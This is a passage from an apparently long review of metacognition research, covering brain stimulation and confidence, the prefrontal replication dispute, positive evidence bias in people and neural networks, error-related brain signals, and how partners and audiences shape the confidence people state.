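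The side of the pulse didn't affect accuracy or response time in either experiment. But confidence separated correct answers from errors less well when the pulse was on the side of the brain that controls the unused hand. A control experiment with 17 people found no such effect when the pulse was over the primary motor cortex, which is more closely tied to movement.

Fleming and colleagues conclude that the effect was mainly on correct answers. This is true of the second experiment, where their estimates imply that confidence in correct answers was about 0.2 points lower when the pulse was on the side for the unused hand. In the first experiment, that difference was less than 0.05 points, and the effect came mostly from errors, where confidence was 0.1 to 0.2 points higher. So the effect on metacognitive sensitivity was consistent across the experiments, although different ratings changed.

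Only the pulse before the response tests whether confidence can change while accuracy stays the same, because a later pulse can't change the response. The earlier pulse also had the clearer effect on M-ratio. This result is consistent with people using information about their actions, but Fleming and colleagues acknowledge that the pulse might instead have added noise to the ratings. In *Revealing subthreshold motor contributions to perceptual confidence*, slight muscle activity before the response was associated with higher confidence, whichever hand it occurred in. If people simply treated activity for the other answer as evidence against their own, activity in the unused hand should have been associated with lower confidence.

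### The dispute over the prefrontal cortex

In 2010, Elisabeth Rounis and colleagues reported that stimulating the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex made metacognition worse. Twenty people said which side of the screen a diamond was on and whether they had seen it clearly. The researchers adjusted the contrast to keep accuracy near 75%. After rapid bursts of magnetic pulses to this region on both sides of the brain, people's clarity ratings tracked their accuracy less well than after sham stimulation.

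*Theta-burst transcranial magnetic stimulation to the prefrontal or parietal cortex* (Bor, Schwartzman and colleagues, 2017) tried to replicate this with 90 people in five groups. Participants rated their confidence instead of clarity, and the control group received real stimulation at the top of the head. In the original study, prefrontal stimulation reduced meta-d′ minus d′ by 0.4 relative to the control. In the replication, the difference was 0.06 in the other direction.

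In a second experiment, 17 of the 27 participants had usable data. After prefrontal stimulation, this measure fell by more than 0.4 in three of them and rose by at least that much in four. No participant got worse after prefrontal stimulation while staying the same after control stimulation. Across both experiments, the data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one of the size Rounis and colleagues had found.

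The argument that followed was mostly about which participants to exclude. Bor and colleagues excluded anyone whose hit rate or false-alarm rate was below 0.05 or above 0.95, for either the choices or the ratings, because small changes near these extremes greatly affect the estimates. A rise in hit rate from 0.50 to 0.54 increases *z* by 0.10, while a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 increases it by 0.68. This rule removed 27 of the 90 people and would have removed 13 of the original 20.

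When Bor and colleagues put the excluded people back into the analysis, they found a significant difference between the prefrontal and control groups. Eugene Ruby, Brian Maniscalco and Megan Peters took this as support for the original finding. In their simulations, keeping such people didn't produce more false positives, so they argued that excluding them only made a real effect harder to find.

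Bor, Barrett and colleagues reply in *Response to Ruby et al* (2018) that a measure that no longer reflects metacognition should not be in the analysis, whatever the false-positive rate. They also note that the difference came more from an unexpected improvement in the control group than from a decline in the prefrontal group. With two other methods of estimating meta-d′, the difference was far from significant even with everyone included. This seems a good reason not to count the replication as a success. But the replication had only 12 people in each of the two main groups after exclusions, and the stimulation may have been too weak to affect metacognition.

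Later studies suggest that the location, task and timing matter:

- *Perceptual metacognition of human faces* reports that stimulating the lateral prefrontal cortex impaired metacognition about which way a face was turned, but not about its emotion. It also cites a study in which prefrontal stimulation improved metacognition.
- *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* describes two monkeys whose metacognitive efficiency fell when researchers stimulated a prefrontal area while they were making a judgment, but not while they were wagering on it by waiting.
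- Mattes and Soutschek (2025), in *Brain stimulation over dorsomedial prefrontal cortex causally affects metacognitive bias*, used a weak electric current and found lower confidence without any change in accuracy or response time.

Even if stimulation reliably affected metacognition alone, that would not show that confidence rests on separate evidence. Stimulation could add noise while the brain turns the evidence for the choice into a confidence rating. The drop in average confidence that Mattes and Soutschek found could simply mean that people became more cautious about giving high ratings.

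### Favoring evidence for the chosen answer

People could also base their confidence on the same evidence as their choice but weigh it differently. Suppose one display contains 6 units of evidence for "right" and 4 for "left", and another contains 9 and 7. With the same noise, the choice should be equally hard, because the difference is 2 in both. Yet people tend to be more confident about the second display, as if they mainly considered the evidence for the answer they chose. Zylberberg, Barttfeld and Sigman described this kind of bias in 2012, and researchers now call it the positive evidence bias.

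In 2017, Megan Peters and colleagues recorded electrical activity from the cortex while people decided whether a picture showed a face or a house, and trained a classifier to estimate the evidence for each. The difference between the two estimates predicted people's choices better than the evidence for the chosen answer alone. Both measures predicted confidence about equally well, so evidence against the choice seemed to add little.

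In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues (2023) argue that ignoring contrary evidence may make sense outside the laboratory, even though it looks irrational. They trained artificial neural networks to classify images of varying contrast and noise, such as handwritten digits, and to predict whether each classification was correct. The networks developed the bias even though the researchers had not built it in.

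In the training images, the evidence for the digit that was present varied much more than the evidence for other digits. A very strong signal for a 4 was therefore a good sign that the image showed a 4, even if there was some signal for a 6. An ideal observer that had learned from such images would give more weight to the evidence for its answer than to the evidence for other digits. This observer explained 89% of the variation in the networks' confidence across test conditions, compared with 82% for a rule that used only the evidence for the chosen answer and 42% for a rule that used the difference between the evidence for the chosen answer and the evidence for the alternative.

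Webb and colleagues then changed the training images. Average confidence had been 5 percentage points higher for images with high contrast and high noise than for equally difficult images with low contrast and low noise. This gap grew to 27 points when only contrast varied during training, reversed when only noise varied, and disappeared when the ratio of contrast to noise was fixed. This is good evidence that experience can produce the bias, although it doesn't show that human experience does. Researchers could investigate that by testing whether the bias in people changes after long practice with unusual images.

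The networks used essentially the same internal variable for classification and confidence. Its sign indicated the answer, and its distance from zero indicated the confidence. Yet when Webb and colleagues analyzed all the layers of a network together, they found much the same result as Peters and colleagues had in the brain. Adding noise to the last layer before the output also reduced meta-d′ more than d′, as Rounis and colleagues had reported for prefrontal stimulation. So neither pattern is enough to show that people use separate evidence for confidence.

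### Comparing many models at once

Most studies test only a few models of confidence, so a model can look good merely because the study left out better ones. *How Do Humans Give Confidence?* (Shekhar and Rahnev, 2023) compared 14 popular models. In some, confidence depends on evidence that arrives after the decision or on evidence for the chosen answer. In others, people calculate the probability of being correct, or confidence comes from a separate process.

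Many of these models make similar predictions for ordinary experiments. For example, all three kinds that Fleming and Daw simulated predict that as a stimulus gets stronger, people will become more confident in their correct answers and less confident in their errors. We therefore can't use this pattern to determine which model is right. Experiments that vary the order of choice and rating, or the evidence for both answers, are more useful because the models predict different results.

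Most models are also limited to two-choice tasks with simple stimuli. *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (Shekhar, Fung and colleagues, 2025) studies confidence beyond such tasks.

### Direct access or inference from cues

Memory researchers have long debated a similar question. When you can't recall a name but feel sure you would recognize it, the direct-access view holds that you are detecting the name in your memory. The inferential view holds that you are judging from cues, such as how easily related facts come to mind or how familiar the question seems. Fleming and Dolan explain that inferential theories can easily account for mismatches between confidence and memory, because a cue may have little to do with whether the name is stored in memory. The direct-access view predicts a much closer match.

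First-order models resemble direct access. Fleming and Dolan argue that findings on decisions contradict the simplest of these models. For instance, confidence can differ between conditions even when accuracy is the same. But a first-order model with added noise or later evidence can explain many of these findings.

In the second-order model, people infer their confidence partly from their own actions. This cue matters most when the original evidence has faded. Fleming and Daw cite an experiment in which people judged whether dots were moving to one side of a line or the other, then estimated their exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the side they had chosen. If they had forgotten some of what they saw, it was reasonable to rely on their earlier choice, so a bias towards a choice does not always mean refusing to accept contrary evidence.

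Like the second-order model, one memory model has two samples of evidence, one for recalling an item and the other for confidence. It predicts that metacognitive sensitivity will improve as the samples become more correlated, whereas the second-order model predicts that sensitivity will fall. The memory model compares the confidence sample with fixed criteria, while the second-order model uses it to infer whether the action was wrong. Fleming and Daw suggest testing the two predictions against each other.

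### What a conflict means in each model

Suppose a woman reports high confidence in an answer on a type of trial she usually opts out of when she can. In a first-order model with no later evidence, her rating and her opt-outs both rest on the evidence behind her choices. The conflict must then come from noise or from how she turns that evidence into a response, such as her criterion for a high rating or her attitude to risk. If the noise affects only the rating, her opt-outs are a better guide to the evidence.

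In the second-order model, a decision to opt out and a confidence rating can both be accurate even when they disagree. Suppose a participant opts out whenever she is less than 60% sure, and the sample behind her confidence, X_conf, is 0. If she hasn't chosen an answer and has only this sample to go on, she is 50% sure and opts out. On an identical trial without that option, she answers and then rates her confidence at 69%, because her answer has given her more information. Fleming and Daw therefore advise caution in comparing measures of confidence that follow a choice with measures that don't.

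If people favor evidence for the answer they chose, their confidence ratings should be highest relative to their accuracy when there is a lot of evidence for both answers. Researchers can test this by strengthening the evidence for both answers while keeping the choice equally difficult. A misleading cue, such as fluency, could also make confidence ratings too high.

A rating below 50% given at the same time as the choice is the hardest result for a first-order model to explain. Later evidence can't be the reason, and the evidence that produced the choice can't favor the other answer. The woman may have pressed the wrong key by accident. If she pressed the key she intended, and the rating is not just noise, she must have had some information about her error that didn't influence her choice.

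## Can the brain register an error that the person does not report?

When someone makes a mistake, researchers can record two electrical signals from her scalp without asking her anything. The error-related negativity is a dip in voltage near the front of the head that peaks within about 100 milliseconds of the mistake. The error positivity is a slower rise further back that peaks 200 to 400 milliseconds after the mistake. According to *Metacognition in human decision-making*, the early signal comes from the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. The source of the later signal is less clear, but may include large parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex.

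Both signals are hard to see on a single trial. In *Decision Processes in Human Performance Monitoring* (Steinhauser and Yeung, 2010), the later signal differed by about 2 microvolts between errors and correct answers, while the voltage varied from trial to trial with a standard deviation of nearly 10 microvolts. Given the voltage at that electrode for one error and one correct answer, you would correctly guess which was the error only about 56% of the time. Researchers therefore average over many trials. When they report a signal after unnoticed errors, they mean that it appeared on average, not after every error.

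### Eye movements that people don't notice

In *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, Nieuwenhuis, Ridderinkhof and colleagues (2001) asked 15 students to look away from a circle that flashed on a screen. Eyes tend to jump towards a flash, so the students often looked the wrong way first. A second after the flash, a cross appeared where they should have been looking, and they pressed a key if they thought they had looked towards the circle.

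Participants looked the wrong way on 18.6% of trials but reported only about two in five of these errors. The early signal followed both reported and unreported errors, with no reliable difference in size. The later signal was much larger after reported errors. Participants slowed down only after errors they reported. Their next correct eye movement took 349 milliseconds to start after a reported error and 321 after an unreported one, compared with an average of 323.

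The students' eyes corrected about 97% of the errors, taking 200 milliseconds for unreported errors and 314 for reported ones. So people can correct a movement without reporting that it was wrong. The same seems to be true of slight muscle activity in the wrong hand. Ficarella, Rochet and Burle found in *Becoming aware of subliminal responses* that people corrected all of these partial errors but were poor at noticing them.

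This doesn't show that the early signal causes the correction. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues cite a study that found a similar signal when people missed a deadline and had nothing left to correct. They also discuss whether a person's attention sometimes goes straight to the right place while her eyes go the wrong way, so she thinks she looked the right way. If so, the correction may just be the intended eye movement happening late.

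### Digits that people don't see

Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, found no early error signal when people hadn't seen what they were responding to. In two experiments with 13 people each, they flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask that made it hard to see. People pressed a key to say whether the digit was above or below 5, then said whether they had seen it and whether they thought their answer was wrong. The first experiment put them under strong time pressure.

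In both experiments, the early signal followed errors about digits that people said they had seen, but not errors about unseen digits. In the first experiment, this held even when the researchers compared only trials on which the mask came 50 milliseconds after the digit appeared, so the difference can't be due to the display alone.

But identical displays don't always give people the same information, and people were much more accurate about the digits they saw. In the first experiment, they did no better than chance on unseen digits. When they pressed a key, their brains may have had no information about which key was right, and so no way to register an error.

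People could still judge better than chance whether their answers about unseen digits were right. Charles and colleagues suggest that people kept gathering evidence about the digit after a hasty answer, as in the two-stage model. In the second experiment, magnetic recordings also showed small differences between errors and correct answers when the digit was unseen, although electrical recordings did not. The brain may therefore have information about an error even when the early signal is missing.

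People had to be encouraged to use this information. In a pilot study, most of them called every answer about an unseen digit an error. The researchers then explained that even a random answer had a 50% chance of being right, and told them to guess whether each answer was correct.

### What the early signal seems to require

Charles and colleagues argue that the two results are compatible because people were unaware of different things. In the eye-movement experiment, they knew where they should look but not where their eyes had gone. In the digit experiment, they knew which key they had pressed but not which was right. If the early signal reflects a mismatch between the actual response and the correct one, the brain needs information about both. It could have information about an eye movement the person didn't notice, since it produced the movement. But it can't compare a key press with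 the correct answer if it has no information about that answer.

An experiment by Scheffers and Coles, which Nieuwenhuis and colleagues describe, fits this explanation. People identified letters that were hard to see and rated how sure they were of being right or wrong. The early signal was large when they were sure they had made a mistake, even if their answer was correct, and small when they made a mistake but were sure they had been right. If someone misreads an H as an S and presses the key for S, the key matches the letter they think they saw, so their brain has no mismatch to detect.

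In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity* (Dumsky, Maier and colleagues, 2025), people could know that they were wrong without knowing the right answer. They had to identify the middle letter in a row while ignoring the letters on either side, which always called for a different key. On a third of trials, a mask took the place of the middle letter. Anyone who pressed the key for the surrounding letters on these trials could tell that it was wrong, but not which of the other two keys was right.

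Of the 33 participants, 21 reported these errors reliably, catching 82% of them on average. After the errors they caught, the early signal was absent, differing by only 0.08 microvolts from the signal after correct answers. The later signal was 2.43 microvolts, about as large as on trials with a visible letter. No answer could be correct when there was no middle letter, so the researchers used correct answers from other trials, which makes the comparison imperfect. When they used a different set of correct answers, they found a small early difference of 0.55 microvolts, but they think the mask caused it.

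*Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling following rostral anterior cingulate cortex lesions in humans* provides further evidence that people don't need a normal early signal to notice errors. It reports that people with damage to part of the anterior cingulate cortex had an impaired early signal but could still report their mistakes. The signal may still help in other situations. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* suggests that the process behind the signal may trigger awareness when strong enough, which would explain why some studies find a larger signal after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones.

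These differences in design don't explain every conflicting result. *Error awareness and the insula* cites a later eye-movement study in which the early signal did vary with awareness. As with blindsight, part of the reason may be that most studies allow only a yes-or-no answer, so researchers may count an error as unnoticed when the person suspected it. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues admit that their method was too crude to capture such doubts. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, question whether the early signal is evidence of unconscious error detection. *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* reports that the effect of awareness on both signals depends on how confident people are in their reports.

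People in the eye-movement experiment may have partly noticed some of the errors they didn't report. Those errors alone could have produced the average signal for unreported errors, even if truly unnoticed errors produced none. That average would then usually be smaller than the one for reported errors, but there was no reliable difference. With only 15 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

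### Evidence of an error or a decision to report it?

The later signal follows reported errors more closely, but it may reflect either the evidence that an answer was wrong or the decision to say so. Steinhauser and Yeung separated these possibilities by changing the payoffs for reporting. Sixteen people judged which of two noisy patches was brighter, then pressed a key if they thought they had made an error. They earned 2 points for reporting an error or for staying silent after a correct answer. In one condition, they lost 10 points for failing to report an error and 2 for a false alarm. The other condition reversed these penalties.

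A person earns the most points by reporting an error whenever she thinks the chance that she was wrong is above 25% in the first condition, and above 75% in the second. People reported 82% of their errors in the first condition and 43% in the second. False alarms also fell, from 21% to 5% of correct answers. So people probably suspected many of the errors they left unreported in the second condition, but had little reason to report them.

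The results fit better with the later signal reflecting evidence of an error than the decision to report one. The signal averaged 2.46 microvolts overall when people reported few errors and 0.97 when they reported many, but it should have been larger when they reported more if it reflected the decision to report. For reported errors, it was 4.64 microvolts under the stricter payoffs and 1.43 under the looser ones. A signal of evidence should show this difference, because people would report only errors with strong evidence under the stricter payoffs. The size of the early signal hardly changed with the payoffs.

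The results clearly favor the view that the later signal tracks evidence of an error rather than the decision to report it. But the signal was also larger across all errors under the stricter payoffs, and evidence alone doesn't explain this because the brightness task was the same in both conditions. Steinhauser and Yeung point out that the difference between the payoff conditions was significantly greater for reported errors than for all errors together. They also combined the electrodes to estimate the signal on single trials, and these estimates distinguished reported errors from unreported ones somewhat better than chance (area under the curve 0.62).

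In *Shared neural markers of decision confidence and error detection* (2015), Annika Boldt and Nick Yeung tested whether the later signal also tracks finer differences in confidence. People compared numbers of dots and rated their confidence on a six-point scale from certainly wrong to certainly right. The signal shrank steadily as confidence rose, whether or not the answer was correct. A classifier trained to recognize errors from brain activity could also predict how confident people were in their correct answers.

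In *Understanding neural signals of post-decisional performance monitoring*, Desender, Ridderinkhof and Murphy (2021) argue that the later signal is the accumulation of evidence after a decision. If so, it would vary with how likely an answer is to be wrong, even when the person doesn't think she has made an error. The later signal also doesn't seem specific to vision. *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks and Predicts Confidence in Different Sensory Modalities* (2025) found it after errors in a hearing task, although the early signal was not prominent there.

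### Typists whose fingers and reports disagree

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump found a disagreement between reports and behavior without recording brain activity. In *Cognitive illusions of authorship reveal hierarchical error detection in skilled typists* (2010), skilled typists copied single words and saw their typing appear on a screen. The computer secretly corrected some of their errors on the screen and inserted errors into some words they had typed correctly.

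In the first of three experiments, the typists described their performance only at the end. In the second, they said after each word whether they had typed it correctly. Their reports mostly matched what appeared on the screen. They took credit for words the computer had corrected and accepted blame for errors it had inserted. In the third, Logan and Crump told them that the computer might correct errors or insert them, and they still often took credit for its corrections.

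But the typists' fingers slowed down after they pressed a wrong key, even if the screen showed the right letter, and did not slow down when they pressed the right key and the screen showed a wrong letter. Logan and Crump conclude that typists detect errors in two ways, one based on what appears on the screen and the other on the keystrokes themselves.

The typists may have noticed more than they reported. A typist might feel her finger slip, see the correct word on the screen and decide that she hadn't slipped after all. That would be reasonable, since screens normally show what people type. Her report would then be an honest judgment based on conflicting evidence, and she would have been at least partly aware of the slip.

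### When is a signal something the person knows?

A signal that a researcher can decode isn't necessarily something the person knows. A doctor can hear a heart murmur that her patient knows nothing about. In the same way, a classifier might recognize errors from brain activity that nothing else in the brain uses. (The same problem arises with probes of language models.)

The classifier may also be detecting something other than the error, such as response speed. Steinhauser and Yeung's participants took about 376 milliseconds to make the errors they later reported and 436 to make those they didn't, so a difference in brain activity could partly reflect speed. Charles and colleagues raise a similar concern about a 2009 study that found an early signal after errors about invisible stimuli, because the study may not have matched response times between errors and correct answers.

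Changes in behavior are better evidence that the brain uses the information. The typists' slowing depended on what they had typed, which they could not have learned from the screen. But slowing alone doesn't prove that the brain detected the error, because whatever made a finger hit the wrong key might also have disrupted the next movement.

Correcting an error seems to require more than slowing down after it, because the person has to produce the right action. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* (2022) reports that typists sometimes correct errors they don't report, so unreported corrections aren't limited to simple eye movements. But the correct movement may already have been under way when the wrong one began. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that the correction depends on the brain detecting the error.

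The later signal also predicts what people choose to do next. In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* (Desender, Murphy and colleagues, 2019), 17 people made a visual judgment and could then ask for more evidence before giving a final answer. A brain signal of low confidence after the first judgment predicted that they would ask. *Confidence predicts speed-accuracy tradeoff for subsequent decisions* found that a similar signal predicted how much evidence people required for their next decision. These choices were sensible, but the signal and the choices might have a common cause. People in both studies could rate their confidence, so the results don't show that people can use information they are unable to report.

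The digit experiment comes closer to showing knowledge. When told to guess, people used information about digits they said they hadn't seen to judge their own accuracy. That information influenced a deliberate answer, so it was available for more than an automatic correction. It would be reasonable to call this weak knowledge, even if the people would have called their answers guesses.

It isn't clear whether the typists could have done the same. Researchers could test this by hiding the screen and asking typists to bet on whether they had typed each word correctly. If their bets tracked their mistakes, they could use information from their keystrokes when the screen didn't contradict it. If their fingers slowed after mistakes but their bets were no better than chance, the information could probably control their fingers but not help them judge their work.

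## How do listeners change the confidence people state?

People sometimes know how sure they are but tell others something different. *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex* (Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an employee who is certain his manager is wrong but speaks tentatively to avoid friction. His private confidence is how likely he thinks he is to be right, and his public confidence is how sure he tells other people he is.

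Researchers can't observe private confidence directly, but they can compare a rating that a partner will see with a choice that affects only the person making it. If a woman tells her partner she is 60% sure but then turns down a free chance to look at the stimulus again, she is probably surer than she said. Researchers could also use a private bet.

### Why a common scale helps

In the experiments in *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), pairs of people saw two brief displays of patches and had to decide which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast than the others. Each person first chose a display alone. If the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer.

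The researchers compared the results with four models of what the partners might share. In the table, s₁ and s₂ are the partners' sensitivities, measured by how sharply their answers change as the difference in contrast grows. The last two columns are worked examples.

| What the partners share | Sensitivity of the pair | Partners with 1 and 1 | Partners with 1 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only, with a coin toss to settle disagreements | (s₁ + s₂)/2 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
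| Choices only, but feedback shows them who is better | The larger of s₁ and s₂ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Confidence | (s₁ + s₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| The evidence itself and how noisy it is | √(s₁² + s₂²) | 1.41 | 1.04 |

Only the confidence model fitted all the results. In the first experiment, 15 pairs with fairly similar sensitivities did better together than their better member did alone. In the second, the researchers secretly added noise to the displays of 11 pairs, sometimes for only one partner. When one person's sensitivity was less than about 40% of the other's, most pairs did worse than their better member, as the model predicts. In this model, confidence is the strength of a person's evidence relative to their own noise. A poor observer sometimes mistakes noise for a strong signal and is then confident without good evidence.

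Pairs who could exchange only their choices did no better than their better member, even with feedback, while pairs who could talk did better even without it. Talking evidently let people compare how sure they were on each trial.

This works only if they use similar words or numbers for similar levels of confidence. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* describes two imaginary cricket umpires, Qodrat and Jalal, who disagree about whether a bowler's foot crossed the line. Suppose Qodrat is 85% sure that it did but, being cautious, rates his confidence 3 out of 6. Jalal is only 60% sure that it didn't but rates his confidence 5. If they go with the higher rating, they choose Jalal's answer. But if their private estimates are well calibrated and independent, the odds that the foot crossed the line are (0.85/0.15) × (0.40/0.60), or about 3.8 to 1, so Jalal's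 answer has only a 21% chance of being right.

A common scale doesn't help if confidence itself is misleading. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2026) describes studies by Asher Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence even when it pointed to the wrong answer. In those cases, pairs did worse than individuals.

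### Matching a partner's confidence

Partners can move towards a common scale by making their average confidence ratings more alike, which psychologists call confidence matching. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Dan Bang and colleagues in which two people answered separately and then saw each other's answers and confidence ratings. The computer chose the answer with the higher rating. Partners' ratings were more similar than those of people who worked alone, especially when they received feedback. Matching made pairs as accurate as possible when the partners had similar ability, but the gains were smaller when their ability differed.

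A simple calculation shows why. Suppose both partners say "sure" on half of their trials, and each is right 90% of the time when sure and 60% when unsure. If they disagree and only one is sure, that person is right 86% of the time, assuming their errors are independent. Now suppose an expert matches how often a novice says "sure", so both still say it half the time. The expert is right on 95% of her sure answers and 85% of her unsure ones, while the novice is right on 65% and 55%. When they disagree and only the novice is sure, the pair follows the novice, who is right 25% of the time.

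An expert would do better not to match a novice's confidence. But partners often don't know which of them is the expert, and matching at least keeps either from winning every disagreement by sounding surer.

Blanchard and colleagues gave 105 pairs general knowledge questions. People answered alone, saw their partner's answer and confidence rating before answering again, or discussed the question and agreed on an answer. Discussion produced the most accurate answers. Partners' confidence became more alike with or without discussion, but this predicted gains in accuracy only when they couldn't talk, probably because people who can explain their reasons depend less on a confidence rating.

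This kind of matching differs slightly from the matching in the 2017 experiment. Blanchard and colleagues compared ratings before and after people learned their partner's answer to the same question. A person who learns that her partner agrees with her has good reason to become more confident, so she may be revising her belief and not just her use of the scale.

### Does matching change private confidence?

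Bang and colleagues designed their 2020 experiment to separate private confidence from public reports. On each trial, 28 people judged whether dots were moving left or right, at one of four levels of difficulty. They then learned which of four partners they had and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The answer with the higher rating became the pair's answer. The partners were simulations with the same accuracy as the participant but different average confidence, so people could earn the most by matching each partner's average confidence.

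People gave higher confidence ratings when the motion was stronger and when their partner was more confident. They learned who their partner was only after choosing, so the partner couldn't have affected the choice.

To estimate private confidence, the researchers fitted a model that predicted each person's ratings in an earlier session from the strength of the motion, the response time and the partner. They then used the model to predict the confidence each person would have stated in the brain scanner if the partner had made no difference.

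Activity in the dorsal and perigenual parts of the anterior cingulate cortex tracked this estimate, as did activity in the lateral frontal pole, near the front of the brain. Only the dorsal part also tracked the rating people gave. The frontal pole was more active with the least and most confident partners, who required the largest adjustments. Its activity was also more closely coupled with that of the dorsal part when ratings were further from the private estimate. Bang and colleagues conclude that the frontal pole helps people turn private confidence into a report that suits the listener. They suggest that earlier links between this region and good metacognition may partly reflect consistent reporting of confidence instead of better insight.

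However, their estimate of private confidence assumes the partner affected only what people said. If a confident partner had really made people feel surer, the researchers would have counted this as a change in reporting too.

In *Normative and Informational Confidence Matching*, Friedemann, Bang and Yeung avoided this assumption by measuring private confidence separately. They ran two experiments, with 29 and 59 people, on simple visual judgments. Each person had two simulated partners, who were both right about 80% of the time. One partner's confidence averaged about 67% and the other's about 92%. On a third of trials, after rating their confidence, people could look at an easier version of the stimulus before giving a final answer, instead of seeing the partner's response. The only drawback of looking was the extra time it took. People didn't know beforehand which trials these would be,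 so they had the same reason to adjust their ratings on every trial.

Everyone took part in two sessions. In one, the answer with the higher confidence rating became the joint answer, and people received feedback on every trial. This gave them a reason to match their partner's confidence, but they could learn little from it about how well they were doing. In the other, people made separate decisions without feedback and earned more for accurate answers and honest ratings. Here a partner's confidence was a useful clue to how hard the task was.

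| | Joint decisions, with feedback | Separate decisions, no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in average rating with the confident partner | 7.4 and 7.5 points | 4.5 and 5.7 points |
| Requests for another look with the confident partner | Slightly more | Slightly fewer |
| Did the partner affect requests when ratings were equal? | Yes, in both experiments | No detectable effect |

The rises in the first row are large, given that people's ratings for right and wrong answers differed by only about 5 points. The last row is the best evidence that people changed what they said without changing what they believed. At the same rating, people in the joint session were more likely to decline another look if their partner was the less confident one, as you would expect if they were surer than they said.

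The evidence that private confidence changed in the other session is weaker. The drop in requests was not significant in either experiment, and the difference between the sessions was significant only in the first (p = 0.08 in the second). The sessions also differed in feedback, rewards and how the final answer was decided, so we can't tell which of these mattered most.

### Overstating confidence for influence or status

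Unlike people who cooperate, who have a reason to match each other's confidence, people who compete may have a reason to exaggerate theirs. In the experiments in *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017), two advisers competed for a client who wanted to find a coin in a black or white urn. On each trial, the client chose which adviser to follow. The advisers then saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The share of black squares was the probability that the coin was in the black urn. Each adviser recommended an urn with one of five levels of confidence, and everyone then saw whether the chosen adviser was right.

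The researchers considered two theories. The first is that an adviser ignored by the client should exaggerate their confidence, because a bold prediction that proves right could win the client back, while the chosen adviser should be cautious. The second is that people become more cautious when they feel rejected and bolder when they feel accepted.

In three groups totaling 119 people, advisers generally overstated their confidence, and slightly more so when the client ignored them (d = 0.28). They exaggerated most when the client ignored them even though they had recently done better than their rival. The same pattern appeared in a fourth group, where real people played all three roles. But about a third of people in the main analysis gave bolder advice when the client chose them. *Blend in or stand out* replicated earlier results with a similar task and linked differences in people's strategies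 to social anxiety.

Because the grid showed the true probability, Hertz and colleagues could measure how far each person's advice departed from the evidence, though this may differ from how far it departed from their private confidence. People saw the grid for only half a second and may have misjudged it, which could explain some of the general overstatement. Misjudgment less easily explains why they exaggerated more when ignored, because the client chose before the grid appeared and the choice gave no clue to where the coin was. Still, being ignored may have made some people want to believe the evidence was stronger.

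People may also sound sure to gain status. *When overconfidence is revealed to others* describes a 2012 study by Cameron Anderson and colleagues in which highly confident people gained higher status whether or not their ability justified their confidence. Others in that study were unlikely to discover the confident people's actual ability. The later research revealed it to group members, who still viewed the overconfident people positively.

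It is unclear how general this is. The theory that ignored advisers should exaggerate also assumes that clients stop trusting advisers who are confident and wrong. In Friedemann and colleagues' experiments, people found the two partners about equally likeable, whereas in Bang's 2017 research, they most liked accurate partners who expressed low confidence. Listeners may forgive overconfidence in someone they admire but not in someone whose advice costs them money.

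According to Anderson's theory, pursuing status leads people to overrate themselves, not just exaggerate to others. If so, the bets they make in private should also be too high.

In *Do we advise as one likes?*, Luo, Zhang and Pan (2025) also describe an alignment bias, in which the opinions of the person seeking advice shape the advice they get. Advisers may want to please that person, but they may also have good reason to change their minds, because another person's opinion can be evidence.

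### Varying the audience

Researchers can tell a change in what people say from a change in what they believe by keeping the evidence the same, varying who will see the rating, and also measuring confidence privately. Suppose a woman judges some dots and is then told that her confidence rating will go to a cautious partner, a bold partner or nobody, chosen at random. She also makes a private bet using the matching-probability method, which gives her an incentive to reveal her confidence. If she tells the cautious partner 60% and the bold one 80%, but her bets imply 70% in both cases, she is adapting her statements to the listener. If her bets change along with her ratings, the partner has probably changed how sure she is.

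Researchers should choose the partner at random on each trial. In *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence*, people worked alone in one session and with a partner in a later one. They had trained until their performance was stable, but practice or tiredness could still have affected their confidence. Researchers should also give feedback or make the difficulty clear, because otherwise a partner's confidence is evidence about how hard the task is.

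Private measures of confidence also have biases. In Friedemann and colleagues' experiments, some people asked for another look on 1% of trials and others on 99%, and this difference probably reflects patience as well as confidence. Comparing each person with themselves removes stable differences like these, but it doesn't remove any effect the partner has on patience.

A more serious difficulty is that public statements may change private beliefs. Someone who exaggerates by telling a partner she is 90% sure may start to believe it and bet accordingly. Researchers might then conclude from her bet that the partner had made her more confident, when her own exaggeration had. Friedemann and colleagues cite evidence that confidence in one task can "leak" into another. Researchers could check for this by having people bet before making the statement on half of the trials and after it on the other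 half. If the audience affects only the bets made after the statement, the statement is probably the cause. But betting first might also influence the statement, since people may want to be consistent.

In Friedemann and colleagues' joint session, people showed no sign of having come to believe their own ratings. They publicly claimed to be surer with the confident partner, but asked for another look slightly more often. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect of public statements on belief.

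## What reasons are there for trusting one measure over another?

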